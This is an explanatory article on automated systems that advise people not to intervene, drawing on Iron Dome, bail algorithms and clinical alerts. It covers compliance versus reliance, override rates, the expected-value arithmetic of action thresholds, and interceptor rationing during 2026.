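# AI systems that recommend deliberate inaction and how humans respond

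## What it means for a machine to advise against acting

A computer at an air-defence battery tracks an incoming rocket, forecasts that it will land in an empty field, and advises the crew not to fire.

An inaction recommendation is advice from a machine not to intervene when intervening is possible. Missile-defense software may advise an operator not to intercept a rocket that is expected to land in an open field. Risk-assessment software may recommend that a judge release a defendant before trial, and prescribing software may advise a doctor against a drug. In each case a person makes the final decision and may override the recommendation. Following the advice carries a risk, because some rockets will miss the field and some released defendants will commit a crime.

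Crews of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, routinely leave rockets alone. Militants launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells into Israel in the summer of 2014, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Israel tried to intercept only the 800 or so that threatened population centres. Holding fire saves interceptors, which cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000 each by the estimates CSIS cites. Shapir (2013), in *Lessons from the Iron Dome*, counted this selectivity among the system's important advantages. The computer works out where a rocket will fall and whether the place is built up, and the decision to engage is based on that.

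Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* described a digital map that shows the crew each rocket's projected impact point and the areas where a rocket can fall safely. The software marks threatening rockets in red and asks the operator's permission to launch an interceptor. The operator can choose another firing plan or override the system by hand. For a rocket headed for a field, then, the advice not to fire consists of a visible track that ends in a safe area, with no request to launch.

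To turn a forecast into advice, a machine needs an action threshold, the probability of harm above which it recommends acting. In Kentucky, according to the economist Albright, judges who set bail already had algorithmic predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added the recommendation that judges not demand money for release at certain levels of predicted risk.

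### Silence and abstention

When an alarm stays quiet, its user can't tell whether it has checked and found no danger or has not registered anything at all. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) reports this problem among users of SpotMe, an experimental assistant that decides when to speak up. Until they inspected a record of its decisions, some could not tell whether it had chosen not to intervene or had not acted yet. One remembered wondering why it was taking so long. Another understood the reason for the silence but would still have preferred a confirmation of being in the right spot. An inaction recommendation supplies that confirmation by showing that the machine has assessed the case and advises doing nothing.

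A machine abstains when it withholds advice. Designers may want this when an answer would probably be wrong or could hurt someone. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a selective adviser on people making financial decisions. It separates the rule that determines when a system withholds advice from what users know and experience of that rule. The distinction also matters in a control room, where a blank display could mean either that the computer is abstaining or that it advises against firing. The crew has to judge the rocket alone in the first case but has an answer to accept or reject in the second, and they can tell which case applies only if someone has explained the rule.

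### Sparing a target and letting harm through

A machine may advise against acting for two different reasons. One is that the target may be harmless, such as an aircraft that could be friendly. If that assessment is right, nobody gets hurt. The other is that the threat is real but the resources needed to stop it are better saved. Suppose a battery has four interceptors left, a rocket is heading for an empty warehouse, and the crew expects a larger salvo within minutes. Advice to let the rocket hit can be sound even though the warehouse will be damaged.

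Overriding the machine means something different in each case. Someone who shoots at a possible friend disputes the machine's identification, while someone who defends the warehouse may fully accept the forecast but disagree that the defense costs too much. The rocket bound for a field is an intermediate case, since it is certainly a weapon but will almost certainly land harmlessly.

Probabilities make the distinction even less clear. Software might recommend release for every defendant with less than a 10% risk of misconduct. Each of these defendants will most likely do nothing wrong. But if the percentages are accurate, about 80 of every thousand defendants with an 8% risk will commit misconduct, and whoever set the threshold could have calculated that beforehand.

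### Why inaction depends on the default

The default is what happens if the person does nothing, and the same choice can be action or inaction depending on the default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend waits for instructions before euthanising it, so doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, so doing nothing brings it a quick death. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish inaction by the agent, who leaves the default alone, from inaction in the outcome, where the act in question does not take place.

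In medicine, the restrained choice often requires action. Once a doctor has put a patient on an antibiotic, the doses continue until someone stops them, so the doctor can continue the treatment by doing nothing. Software that advises stopping the drug therefore recommends an action, while software that advises against starting it recommends inaction. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that an adviser biased toward inaction might let a scheduled operation go ahead but decline to arrange an unscheduled one for the same patient with the same medical risks.

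Bail is harder to classify because the defendant is already under arrest and the judge has to decide either way. Release still counts as inaction by the state, because detention is the intervention and the rules make release the default. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, report that the judges are instructed to release most defendants while minimising the risk of misconduct before trial. This default comes from law rather than from what would physically happen if no one acted, and a judge may well experience signing a release order as taking action.

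### Four outcomes and two errors

Whether the advice was right depends on what would have happened without any intervention.

| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine advises acting** | Correct warning | False alarm; acting on it is a needless action |
| **Machine advises not acting** | False all-clear, if the person follows the advice and acting would have prevented the harm | Correct advice to hold back; overriding it is a needless action |

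A false all-clear is a recommendation not to act, followed by a harm that acting would have prevented. Advice not to launch an interceptor that would have missed anyway is not a false all-clear, because it made no difference to the damage. A needless action is an intervention against something that would have done no harm, whether the person was obeying a false alarm or overriding good advice to hold back. Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Israeli forces launched an interceptor near Gaza at a false target that turned out to be their own side's fire, so the launch was needless whatever the computer had advised.

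What people count as harm can also change which cell a case belongs in. During the 2014 fighting, an Iron Dome officer followed air-force policy and let a rocket fall about a mile outside the perimeter fence of Ben-Gurion Airport. Oren reported in *Israel Chose Not to Intercept the Rocket that Landed Outside Ben-Gurion Airport* that the Air Force then changed its interception orders to prevent further disruption at the airport. The policy could look wrong afterwards even if the forecast of the impact point was correct.

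A mistaken release is easier to detect than a needless detention. As Angelova and colleagues point out, courts observe misconduct only among the defendants whom judges release. A mistaken release leads to a missed hearing or a new arrest, but nobody learns how a needlessly detained person would have behaved. Judges who learn from the outcomes they see will therefore learn more about their mistaken releases than about their needless detentions.

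### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is acting when the machine signals danger, and reliance is refraining from action when it signals no danger or stays silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* gave an early hint that the two are separate, because students in the experiment kept responding to a warning light even when it carried no valid information. Meyer then developed the distinction for warning systems in general in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Both terms describe observable behaviour without implying a psychological cause. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) regard this as their main practical merit in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*. People sometimes report high trust in a machine and then do the job by hand. Research on AI advice, such as the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026),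 often uses "reliance" more broadly to mean any use of a machine's advice.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured the two responses separately. Eighty students inspected simulated products and sorted out the faulty ones, at first unaided and later with a red cue reading "Sort out" or a green one reading "Pass". The green cue is an explicit inaction recommendation. From each student's hits and false alarms the researchers calculated a cut-off *c*, which is higher the more evidence the student needs before rejecting a product. They then compared cut-offs:

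- compliance = *c* unaided − *c* with a red cue
- reliance = *c* with a green cue − *c* unaided

A student shows compliance by rejecting products more readily after a red cue, and reliance by becoming more reluctant to reject them after a green cue. The two measures are calculated in a way that allows them to differ.

Compliance and reliance can diverge because they respond to different failures. Frequent false alarms lead people to verify each alarm before responding, which lowers compliance, while missed dangers lead them to keep watch for themselves, which lowers reliance. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that reflect a real danger, and the negative predictive value is the share of all-clears that are correct. Wiczorek and Meyer set both at 0.9 for their better system and 0.7 for the worse one, with half of all products faulty. When harm is rare, a high negative predictive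 value is weak evidence that a machine can detect danger. If inaction would lead to harm in 4 cases out of 100, a machine that always advises inaction is right 96% of the time.

Compliance and reliance are not completely separate, however. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* reports an experiment that varied how often warnings and all-clears were correct. Compliance did not depend on how often all-clears were correct, but reliance did depend on how often warnings were correct, as measured by people's cut-offs and response times, though not by their confidence ratings. False alarms can therefore affect how people treat advice to do nothing, even if that advice has been consistently good.

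### Comparing override rates

The override rate for inaction recommendations is the share that people go against by acting. It does not measure error. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, and *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that a clinician's override is valuable information about what the patient needs. The second claim is too broad as a general rule, because the share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, in which assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

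A low override rate also does not prove that the machine influenced anyone. A judge who agrees with the software's recommendation to release a defendant is not following it if she would have released the defendant anyway. Raji and Liu (2025) build this distinction into their model of judges' decisions in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. Measuring influence requires a comparison with what people do unaided. In *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, people comply if a necessary action becomes more likely with the warning system than without it.

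Override rates vary widely even for one type of advice. Poly and colleagues list a study in which doctors overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on the general ward. At least three obstacles make it hard to compare rates across different settings.

How often a judge overrides software depends partly on the software's threshold. Suppose a judge detains anyone with a risk above 20%. If the software also recommends detention above 20%, the judge never overrides it. If the software's threshold rises to 30%, the same judge overrides every recommendation to release a defendant between 20% and 30%, even though the judge's own standard hasn't changed. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who merely prefers a different rate then has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. The threshold might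 also affect how much judges heed the software. Raji and Liu simulated this with data from a Wisconsin court, assuming that judges heed the software less as it labels more defendants high-risk. Lowering the threshold reduced the software's measured effect on decisions. This result depends on that assumption, so it illustrates a possibility and is not a finding about real judges.

An override rate can also measure either action or inaction, depending on what the alert recommends. A doctor who overrides a drug-interaction alert goes ahead and prescribes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended medication for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and most overrides of that alert left the treatment unchanged for the time being.

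The remaining problem is how to count overrides. The kidney study classed 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%, as overridden. In 650 of those cases the doctor had chosen "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". If these are counted as postponements instead, the rate falls to 7%. The choice of denominator matters as much. In a study of infusion pumps for newborns, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, staff overrode 73.6% of alerts, but alerts appeared in only 4.3% of infusion starts, so there were about three overrides per hundred starts. The same confusion could arise in air defence. If a computer recommends firing at 20 rockets and leaving 80 alone, and the crew fires at all 20 and at 8 of the 80, it has overridden 10% of the inaction recommendations and 8% of all recommendations, and 29%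 of its launches went against advice.

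## How an air-defence computer decides to let a rocket fall

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a battle-management computer and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors. It can defend up to 150 square kilometres, by the figures CSIS gives, or roughly a square 12 kilometres on a side. From launch to advice, the process runs like this:

1. The radar detects the rocket and measures its position over and over as it flies. The manufacturer puts the radar's capacity at up to 1,100 targets.
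2. The computer fits a trajectory to the measurements. Once the motor of an unguided rocket burns out, only gravity, air drag and wind shape its path, so a short stretch of good measurements settles most of the rest of the flight.
3. The computer extends the trajectory to the ground. This gives a predicted impact point and, around it, an error region where the rocket may also come down.
4. The computer compares the result with a map of protected areas. People draw that map in advance, and they can redraw it, as the Israeli Air Force in effect did after the rocket near Ben-Gurion Airport.
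5. If the rocket threatens a protected area, the software looks for a way to stop it. Within a few seconds it works through more than 800 possible intercepts per target, according to Defense Update, while respecting no-fire zones and keeping clear of friendly aircraft. Only then does it ask the operator for permission to launch.

Public descriptions give about this much detail. RTX's *Short-range air defense*, a page by the American company that co-produces the system, confirms that Iron Dome ignores harmless rockets but gives no probability threshold for treating a rocket as a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iron Dome* (2016) notes that Israel withheld the technical details for several years. The calculations below therefore use the textbook method for such a decision. Iron Dome's software may use a simpler or more elaborate rule.

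### From an error region to a probability

No radar can predict the impact point exactly. *Impact Point Prediction for Thrusting Projectiles in the Presence of Wind* found that the length of observation, the wind and the accuracy of the sensor all significantly affected predictions for projectiles that fly within the atmosphere. A forecast should therefore include a measure of its uncertainty. *Prediction and Control of Projectile Impact Point using Approximate Statistical Moments* (2017) describes the impact point by a mean and a variance.

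Astronomers solve the same problem when they estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, and *The partial banana mapping* (2019) describes the standard method. A covariance matrix, *C*, records how large the errors in the asteroid's estimated position and velocity are and how they are correlated. A second matrix, *B*, describes how far a small error in each of those quantities shifts the point of arrival on a flat target plane. The product *BCB*ᵀ gives the spread of the arrival point on that plane. Astronomers then add up the probability density of the errors over the part of the plane that the Earth covers to get the probability of impact.

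For a rocket, the plane is the ground and the outline of a town takes the place of the Earth's disc:

*p* = ∬ *f*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*, taken over the protected zone

Here *f* is the probability density of the impact point, which is highest at the predicted point and decreases away from it. The probability *p* is the density-weighted share of the error region that lies inside the zone.

The chance that a rocket reaches a town can depend heavily on the spread of the prediction errors, even when the predicted impact point on the crew's map stays the same. In an invented example, that point is in a field 700 metres short of a large town, and errors along the line of flight follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 400 metres, the rocket must fly at least 1.75 standard deviations too far to reach the town, and the chance of that is 4%. The chance drops to about 0.02% with a standard deviation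 of 200 metres and rises to 19% with 800 metres.

Further tracking usually shrinks the error region, which is a reason to wait. If the estimated 4% chance of hitting the town is accurate, later measurements will point to the field for about 24 of every 25 such rockets and to the town for the other one. But waiting leaves less time to intercept the rocket.

*Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for a very different weapon, an orbiting interceptor that has to hit a long-range missile soon after launch. Between 30 and 45 seconds into its flight, the missile travels less than 10 kilometres, so the defence has very little information about where it is going. A defence that commits an interceptor at that stage could waste it on a missile that poses no serious threat. By 75 seconds the missile has covered about 70 kilometres, and the defence can predict the intercept point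 much better. Iron Dome's engagements are on a different scale, but a battery that fires early also has to act on a less precise prediction.

### What a launch has to be worth

A probability of 4% is not yet advice. To get from one to the other, the defender needs four more quantities:

- *L*, the loss if the rocket hits the protected zone
- *e*, the chance that interception works
- *c*, the price of the interceptor
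- *v*, the value of keeping the interceptor for a later rocket

If the crew does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it fires, the rocket still gets through with probability 1 − *e*, so the expected damage falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*), but the defender has given up an interceptor worth *c* + *v*. Firing comes out ahead when the damage it prevents, on average, exceeds what the interceptor is worth:

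*p* × *L* × *e* > *c* + *v*

Dividing both sides by *L* × *e* gives the action threshold, (*c* + *v*) / (*L* × *e*).

In another invented example, a hit costs $5 million, interception works 90% of the time and an interceptor costs $50,000. If interceptors are plentiful, keeping one for later has no extra value, so *v* = 0. The threshold is then $50,000 / $4.5 million, or about 1.1%. If they are scarce and *v* = $400,000, the threshold is $450,000 / $4.5 million, or 10%.

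Firing at the rocket with a 4% chance of hitting the town prevents an average of $180,000 in damage. That is well above $50,000 and well below $450,000, so the computer should advise firing in the first case and holding fire in the second. The two cases differ only in the number of interceptors in stock.

Estimates of a Tamir's price run from $20,000 to $100,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. With *v* = 0, the threshold is 0.4% at the lowest price and 2.2% at the highest. Published success rates for Iron Dome run from 75% to 97%, and across that range the threshold falls only from 1.3% to 1.0%. In this example, whether the interceptors work 75% or 97% of the time hardly affects which rockets to leave alone, but a shortage of interceptors affects it a great deal.

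The loss *L* is harder to set because it covers deaths and injuries as well as buildings, and someone must decide how to weigh them. It also depends on what people on the ground do. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, by the operations researcher Michael Armstrong, mentions a direct hit in August 2022 that badly damaged a home while the occupants stayed unhurt in their shelter. Sirens and shelters lower *L*, which raises the threshold for firing under this rule.

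### What an unfired interceptor is worth

The value *v* has to be estimated from the rockets that may still arrive. Suppose, in the same invented town, there is a 31% chance that firing now will leave the battery with no interceptor for a later rocket that arrives before new supplies and has a 30% chance of hitting. An interceptor saved for that rocket would prevent $1.35 million in damage on average and cost $50,000, for a net gain of $1.3 million. Multiplying that gain by 31% gives about $400,000, the figure used above. A full battery holds 60 to 80 interceptors, according to CSIS, so *v* may be close to zero at the start of a small attack and rise steeply during a large one.

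*The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) analyses this sort of choice mathematically, for an aircraft with a fixed number of missiles that meets enemy planes at random times. At each encounter, the pilot decides how many missiles to fire and how many to save. Firing more raises the chance of destroying the enemy, but each extra missile adds less than the one before. The paper treats three seemingly obvious claims as conjectures in need of proof: that a pilot should fire more freely near the end of the flight, that a pilot with more missiles should fire more now, and that such a pilot should also save more for later.

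Real defenders also face several threats at once. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) models a commander who has the same small number of shots in every round and sees after each round which threats survived. Some threats are harder to destroy than others, so the most dangerous one is not always the best one to shoot at. The paper examines how close simple rules can come to the best possible policy, which matters when the commander has seconds to decide.

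The rule above also assumes a particular goal. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) distinguishes two goals. A "preferential" defence maximises the expected value of the places it protects, while a "subtractive" defence minimises the total value of the attacking weapons that survive. The preferential goal supports letting a rocket fall in a field because the field isn't one of the protected places. Under the subtractive goal, the rocket would still be worth shooting down unless someone had set its value to zero.

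Shortage affects how many interceptors to fire as well as whether to fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some sources suggest Iron Dome launches two Tamirs at each rocket. If each has a 90% chance of success and they fail independently, the second raises the overall chance from 90% to 99%. Those 9 percentage points are worth *p* × $450,000 in the invented example. When interceptors are plentiful, a second launch pays only if *p* is above about 11%. With *v* = $400,000 it never pays, even for a rocket that is certain to hit. A defender who runs short should therefore give up the second shot long before the first.

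### How a correct forecast ends in a hit

If the battery with scarce interceptors lets 25 rockets through, each with a 4% chance of hitting the town, on average one will hit. The chance of at least one hit is about 64% (1 − 0.96^25). Someone who follows the computer's advice every time will therefore probably see a rocket hit the town, even if every forecast was right.

The advice was also right, given its inputs. Firing at all 25 rockets would have prevented an average of $4.5 million in damage, but the interceptors would have cost $1.25 million and the defender would have lost $10 million worth of protection against later rockets. The $10 million assumes that *v* stays constant. In practice *v* would rise with each launch, which strengthens the case for holding fire. The defender should expect one hit from the 25 rockets. Since interception works nine times in ten, that means 0.9 false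 all-clears on average, and the remaining 0.1 represents hits that an interceptor would have failed to stop.

The 64% figure assumes that the errors are independent. With one wrong estimate of the wind, a whole salvo could land further away than the computer predicts. The expected number of hits would still be one, but most salvos would produce no hits and a few would produce several. That could be worse for a town than the average suggests, because its emergency services may be able to handle one burning building but not four.

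None of this helps if the probabilities are wrong. If the computer assigns a 4% chance to rockets that hit 12% of the time, the same 25 rockets will produce three hits on average, and the crew should have fired even with *v* at $400,000. A single hit isn't enough to tell whether the true rate is 4% or 12%. That takes a long record of forecasts and impacts, and no such record for Iron Dome is public.

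### How many rockets Israel has left alone

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) do publish totals for each round of fighting. The table shows these totals along with numbers calculated from them.

| Fighting | Rockets | Intercepted | Claimed success rate | Headed for populated areas | Headed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2014 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | about 4,500 fired | 735 | about 90% | about 800 | about 3,600 |
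| May 2019 (Binnie) | 690 fired | 240 | 86% | about 280 (implied) | about 410 (implied) |
| August 2022 (The National Interest) | 975 arriving | 380 | 97% | about 392 (implied) | about 583 (implied) |

In 2019, according to Binnie's *IDF reports good Iron Dome performance*, militants fired 690 rockets in 48 hours and Iron Dome intercepted 240. The IDF put its success rate at 86% of the rockets fired at urban areas, which implies that about 280 rockets threatened those areas and about 40 got through. The remaining 410 or so were headed elsewhere, including any that came down inside Gaza, so the 450 rockets that were not intercepted are not a count of those Israel chose to let fall. Rocket fire killed three Israelis in those two days.

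Armstrong did the same calculation for the 975 rockets that arrived over Israel in August 2022, leaving out about 200 that malfunctioned and fell in Gaza. Twelve hit populated areas, and 583 (about 60% of the 975) landed in open fields or at sea. That share was down from 76% in 2014 and 64% in 2021 because a growing proportion of rockets threatened populated areas. Letting harmless rockets fall saves fewer interceptors as the other side's aim improves.

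All of these numbers come from the military, whose accounts don't always agree, and outsiders can't check them. In one briefing in August 2022, the IDF gave past interception rates of 89% for 2014 and 86% for 2012. At another briefing two days earlier, which included an Iron Dome battalion commander, the rates were 80% and 75%. Armstrong offers several possible innocent explanations, such as some figures covering one battalion rather than the whole force, but also points out that the IDF has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants its enemies to believe in the system. His research suggests that the 2012 rate was probably overstated. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he was sceptical of the claimed rates of 85% and 90%. The reported number of interceptions in 2014 also varies, from 692 in the IDF figures that Binnie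 cites to 735 elsewhere.

These disputes are about whether interceptors hit their targets. Evaluating advice to do nothing depends more on how often rockets that the computer had judged harmless landed on populated areas, which the published totals don't show. The twelve hits in August 2022 may include rockets that interceptors missed, rockets that the software had marked as safe, or both, and the totals don't separate them. A misjudged rocket might not even lower the official success rate, because the IDF decides which rockets count as threats. If it uses the computer's forecast to decide, rockets wrongly marked as safe are left out of the calculation.

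### Rationing interceptors in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and stocks of interceptors fell fast. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that the U.S. and its allies used more than 11,000 munitions of all kinds in the first 16 days. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing U.S. officials, that American forces had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors, about half of the Pentagon's inventory, to defend Israel. THAAD shoots down ballistic missiles at high altitude. According to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, about 250 THAAD interceptors remained by late July, along with fewer than 1,000 for Patriot, the other main American system against ballistic missiles. CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration*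 reported that American industry could not replace the missiles quickly enough. CSIS estimated that restoring prewar stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors would take three years or more.

In terms of the rule, *v* had gone up. The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* cites an anonymous U.S. official who said stocks were so depleted that American forces were no longer shooting down every Iranian missile and drone aimed at U.S. and allied targets. They let missiles through only where they judged that a strike would not endanger American lives. NBC News had revealed the tactic a few days earlier. U.S. Central Command did not reply to The Intercept's request for comment.

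A missile aimed at an empty hangar, unlike a rocket bound for a field, may have a high *p* and a small *L*. In the invented example, a missile with a 90% chance of destroying a $400,000 building justifies spending $324,000 to stop it. A defender with plenty of interceptors should fire, but one who values each at $450,000 should not. By the official's account, American forces based the decision on danger to human life and did not price every building, which amounts to setting *L* very high wherever Americans might be and low elsewhere. The condition as reported covers U.S. lives but leaves open how commanders weighed the lives of allied troops or local civilians.

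A defender can also save interceptors by firing fewer at each incoming missile or drone, though this raises the chance of one getting through. By the calculation above, it should do this before letting a missile through deliberately. *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack* (Finley, 2026) summarises a CSIS analysis which warned that American forces might start firing fewer. The Pentagon rejected the suggestion that its capabilities had shrunk, and its spokesman said that the military "has everything it needs". A third option is to use cheaper weapons where they suffice. Ukraine and some of its allies already do this against slow drones, but ballistic missiles dive at more than five times the speed of sound and leave few alternatives to Patriot, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August.

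Israel may also have rationed interceptors. The Jerusalem Post, citing JINSA, an American security think tank, describes reports that the IDF chose to conserve interceptors by not intercepting some ballistic missiles. Each of these missiles carried 24 to 80 small bombs, which can scatter even when the interception succeeds. To prevent that, an interceptor must hit the missile before it re-enters the atmosphere. A later shot has a low *e* because it may hit the missile and still fail to prevent much of the damage.

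The reports from 2026 describe choices by American and Israeli forces and mention no software that advised anyone to hold fire. The available information about the computers concerns their forecasts. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, a field manual that covers THAAD, explains that the radar classifies each object it tracks and identifies a ballistic missile as a threat from its predicted impact point. Patriot also tracks a missile and predicts its path by computer. An officer could hardly judge whether a strike will endanger lives without such a forecast, but would need another source to know who is inside the building at the impact point.

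The forecast of where a missile will land is also less reliable than it is for rockets from Gaza. The Intercept's source said that operators can steer some of the Iranian missiles in flight. A steered missile may not follow the trajectory that the computer calculated from its first seconds or minutes of flight, so a predicted impact point in an empty corner of a base is weaker evidence that everyone on the base is safe.

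## What air-defence crews do with the advice

Iron Dome's software needs the crew's approval to launch an interceptor. The crew can approve, choose another firing plan, take manual control, or withhold approval and let the incoming rocket through. Firing begins as soon as the operator approves, according to Defense Update, but the crew can still destroy the interceptor after launch. In November 2015, a radar error led a crew to fire at a nonexistent target, and the operators triggered the interceptor's self-destruct mechanism, as Altair's *Ostrzał, którego nie było* (2015) reported.

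Soldiers get no such request for a rocket headed for a field, so they would have to start a launch unprompted. Defense Update mentions manual override only as a way to assign a particular weapon, which leaves it unclear whether a crew can fire at a track that the software has marked as safe. In Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, an operator named Elisha suggests that it can. He explains that soldiers have the final say because a child might be playing in a sandy area outside the city, where the radar would not detect the child. That would be a very good reason to override the advice, but soldiers in a control trailer can't see the child either, so somebody would have to tell them.

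### How long the crew has

In early 2024, an Iron Dome officer responsible for the Haifa region, identified only as Lieutenant O, approved each launch for the crew. O said in The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control* that some threats have to be shot down, and with others "you let it go". Some incidents leave only three to five seconds to consider everything and fire, while others allow more time, and the trajectory quickly shows which kind it is. The IDF's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* gives a limit of under seven seconds for the 2014 war.

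Nobody can work out a trajectory independently in five seconds. A soldier can notice that the predicted impact point is close to the edge of a town, or remember something missing from the software's data, such as an outdoor event in a park. Without such a fact, the soldier has little basis for disagreeing with the forecast, because the forecast and the evidence on the screen come from the same radar.

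Crews under heavy fire have even less time to consider the advice. Another officer, Lieutenant N, commanded a battery near Gaza on the morning of October 7, 2023, when militants fired around 3,000 rockets in four hours, or about one every five seconds, though a single battery would not have had to deal with all of them. N told The Jerusalem Post that the work becomes "all automatic in your head".

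Most of the human judgement therefore comes earlier, when commanders write the orders and draw the map of protected areas. O called the decisions "very defined" but also thought they required creativity. The officer who let the rocket fall near Ben-Gurion Airport, for instance, was following air-force policy. Slower threats allow more deliberation. When an enemy drone came to collect intelligence, O had time to ask a superior for permission before shooting it down.

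### No public override rate

No public data show how often crews fire at a rocket that the computer would have left alone, though crews certainly face enough decisions to produce a rate. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025), citing military data, counts more than 26,000 aerial threats launched at Israel between the start of the war in October 2023 and early October 2024. If computers had advised holding fire for half of them and crews had overridden 1% of that advice, they would have fired against it 130 times.

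The published totals would not show when crews fired at rockets the system had advised them to leave alone. If a crew had shot down a rocket bound for a field in August 2022, that rocket would probably have counted as one of the 380 successful interceptions.

Individual launches are also hard to interpret. The Times of Israel's *Perfect storm* reports that on November 15, 2020, Iron Dome fired at two rockets heading for central Israel and missed, and that both appeared to land in unpopulated areas. The crew may have overridden advice to hold fire, or the software may have recommended firing because the rockets had some chance of hitting a town.

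To calculate an override rate, the military would need a log that recorded, for every rocket:

- what the software advised at the last moment when the crew could still fire
- whether the battery had an interceptor that could reach the rocket
- whether the crew launched, and whether it did so on its own judgement or under a standing order
- where the rocket landed or, if an interceptor destroyed it, where it would have landed

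The override rate should include only cases in which the crew could have fired. The landing points would then show how many of the overrides were needless. Experimenters can measure this rate much more easily, because they control the advice and record every response.

### The machine-gun fire of March 2018

On the night of March 25, 2018, Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise. Iron Dome misidentified bursts of machine-gun fire as rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community near the border. Sirens went off across the region shortly before midnight, and thousands of people ran to shelters. Ahronheim (2018) reports in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* that crews launched ten interceptors, at a cost of close to half a million dollars. Gross reports about 20 in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. Although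 nobody had fired a rocket, Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions in response.

The next day Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks. The crew had five seconds to decide, and Haimovich considered the battery commander's decision to fire correct. According to Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, the air force's inquiry blamed simple risk aversion. In Guttman's *IDF official* (2018), another senior officer says that if he had to choose between taking a risk and not taking one, "I'd rather not", and Haimovich says that cost plays no part in such decisions. But Haimovich also told reporters that the air force tries to balance sensitivity against false alarms and unneeded launches,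 so it must give some weight to avoiding needless action.

The crew launched needlessly that night because they complied with a false alarm. They did not override the machine, so even a perfect log of overrides would have no entries for that night.

The settings already favoured action. A more sensitive detector classifies objects as rockets on weaker evidence, so it misses fewer real rockets but mistakes more bullets for them. Commanders could get a similar effect by lowering the firing threshold, and crews would then fire at more real rockets that were going to miss. Either choice means more needless actions but fewer false all-clears.

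That can be a reasonable exchange. In the invented town used earlier, firing at a rocket that is certain to hit prevents an average of $4.5 million in damage, which equals the cost of nine $500,000 salvos. The comparison leaves out the panic, the tank fire and the interceptors' value against later attacks. It also leaves out Gross's point that residents may take the next siren less seriously.

### When nobody fired

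A threat can get through because a person misjudges it, the machine fails, or the crew fires and misses. Early on July 19, 2024, a drone launched by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed a man. Fabian (2024) reports in *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes* that the air force had followed the drone for at least six minutes, but no sirens sounded because nobody had classified it as a threat.

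In *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, Lappin and Binnie report that an air-force official blamed human error. The official said that the air force did not rely on automatic classification and that operators interpreted the radar data themselves to rule out birds, clouds and harmless aircraft. The system detected the drone and a person mistakenly gave the all-clear, so the operator was not following a computer's advice to do nothing. Nobody fired at the drone, so this was not a failed attempt to intercept it either.

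But "human error" may not be the whole explanation. *Iran Update, July 22, 2024* (Campa, Braverman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the drone used civilian flight corridors and dropped off the radar, which would have made it hard for anyone to identify. A second drone was approaching from the east at about the same time. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv*, the soldier at the screen either missed the blip or dismissed it after nine months of false ones.

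Those false blips are part of the trade-off that commanders faced in 2018. The more harmless objects a sensitive detector shows, the more practice operators get in dismissing them. The military responded to the Tel Aviv attack by doubling the number of radar operators. If one operator misses 1 threat in 10, two who work independently will both miss only 1 in 100. But two operators who have watched the same false blips for months may well dismiss the same real threat.

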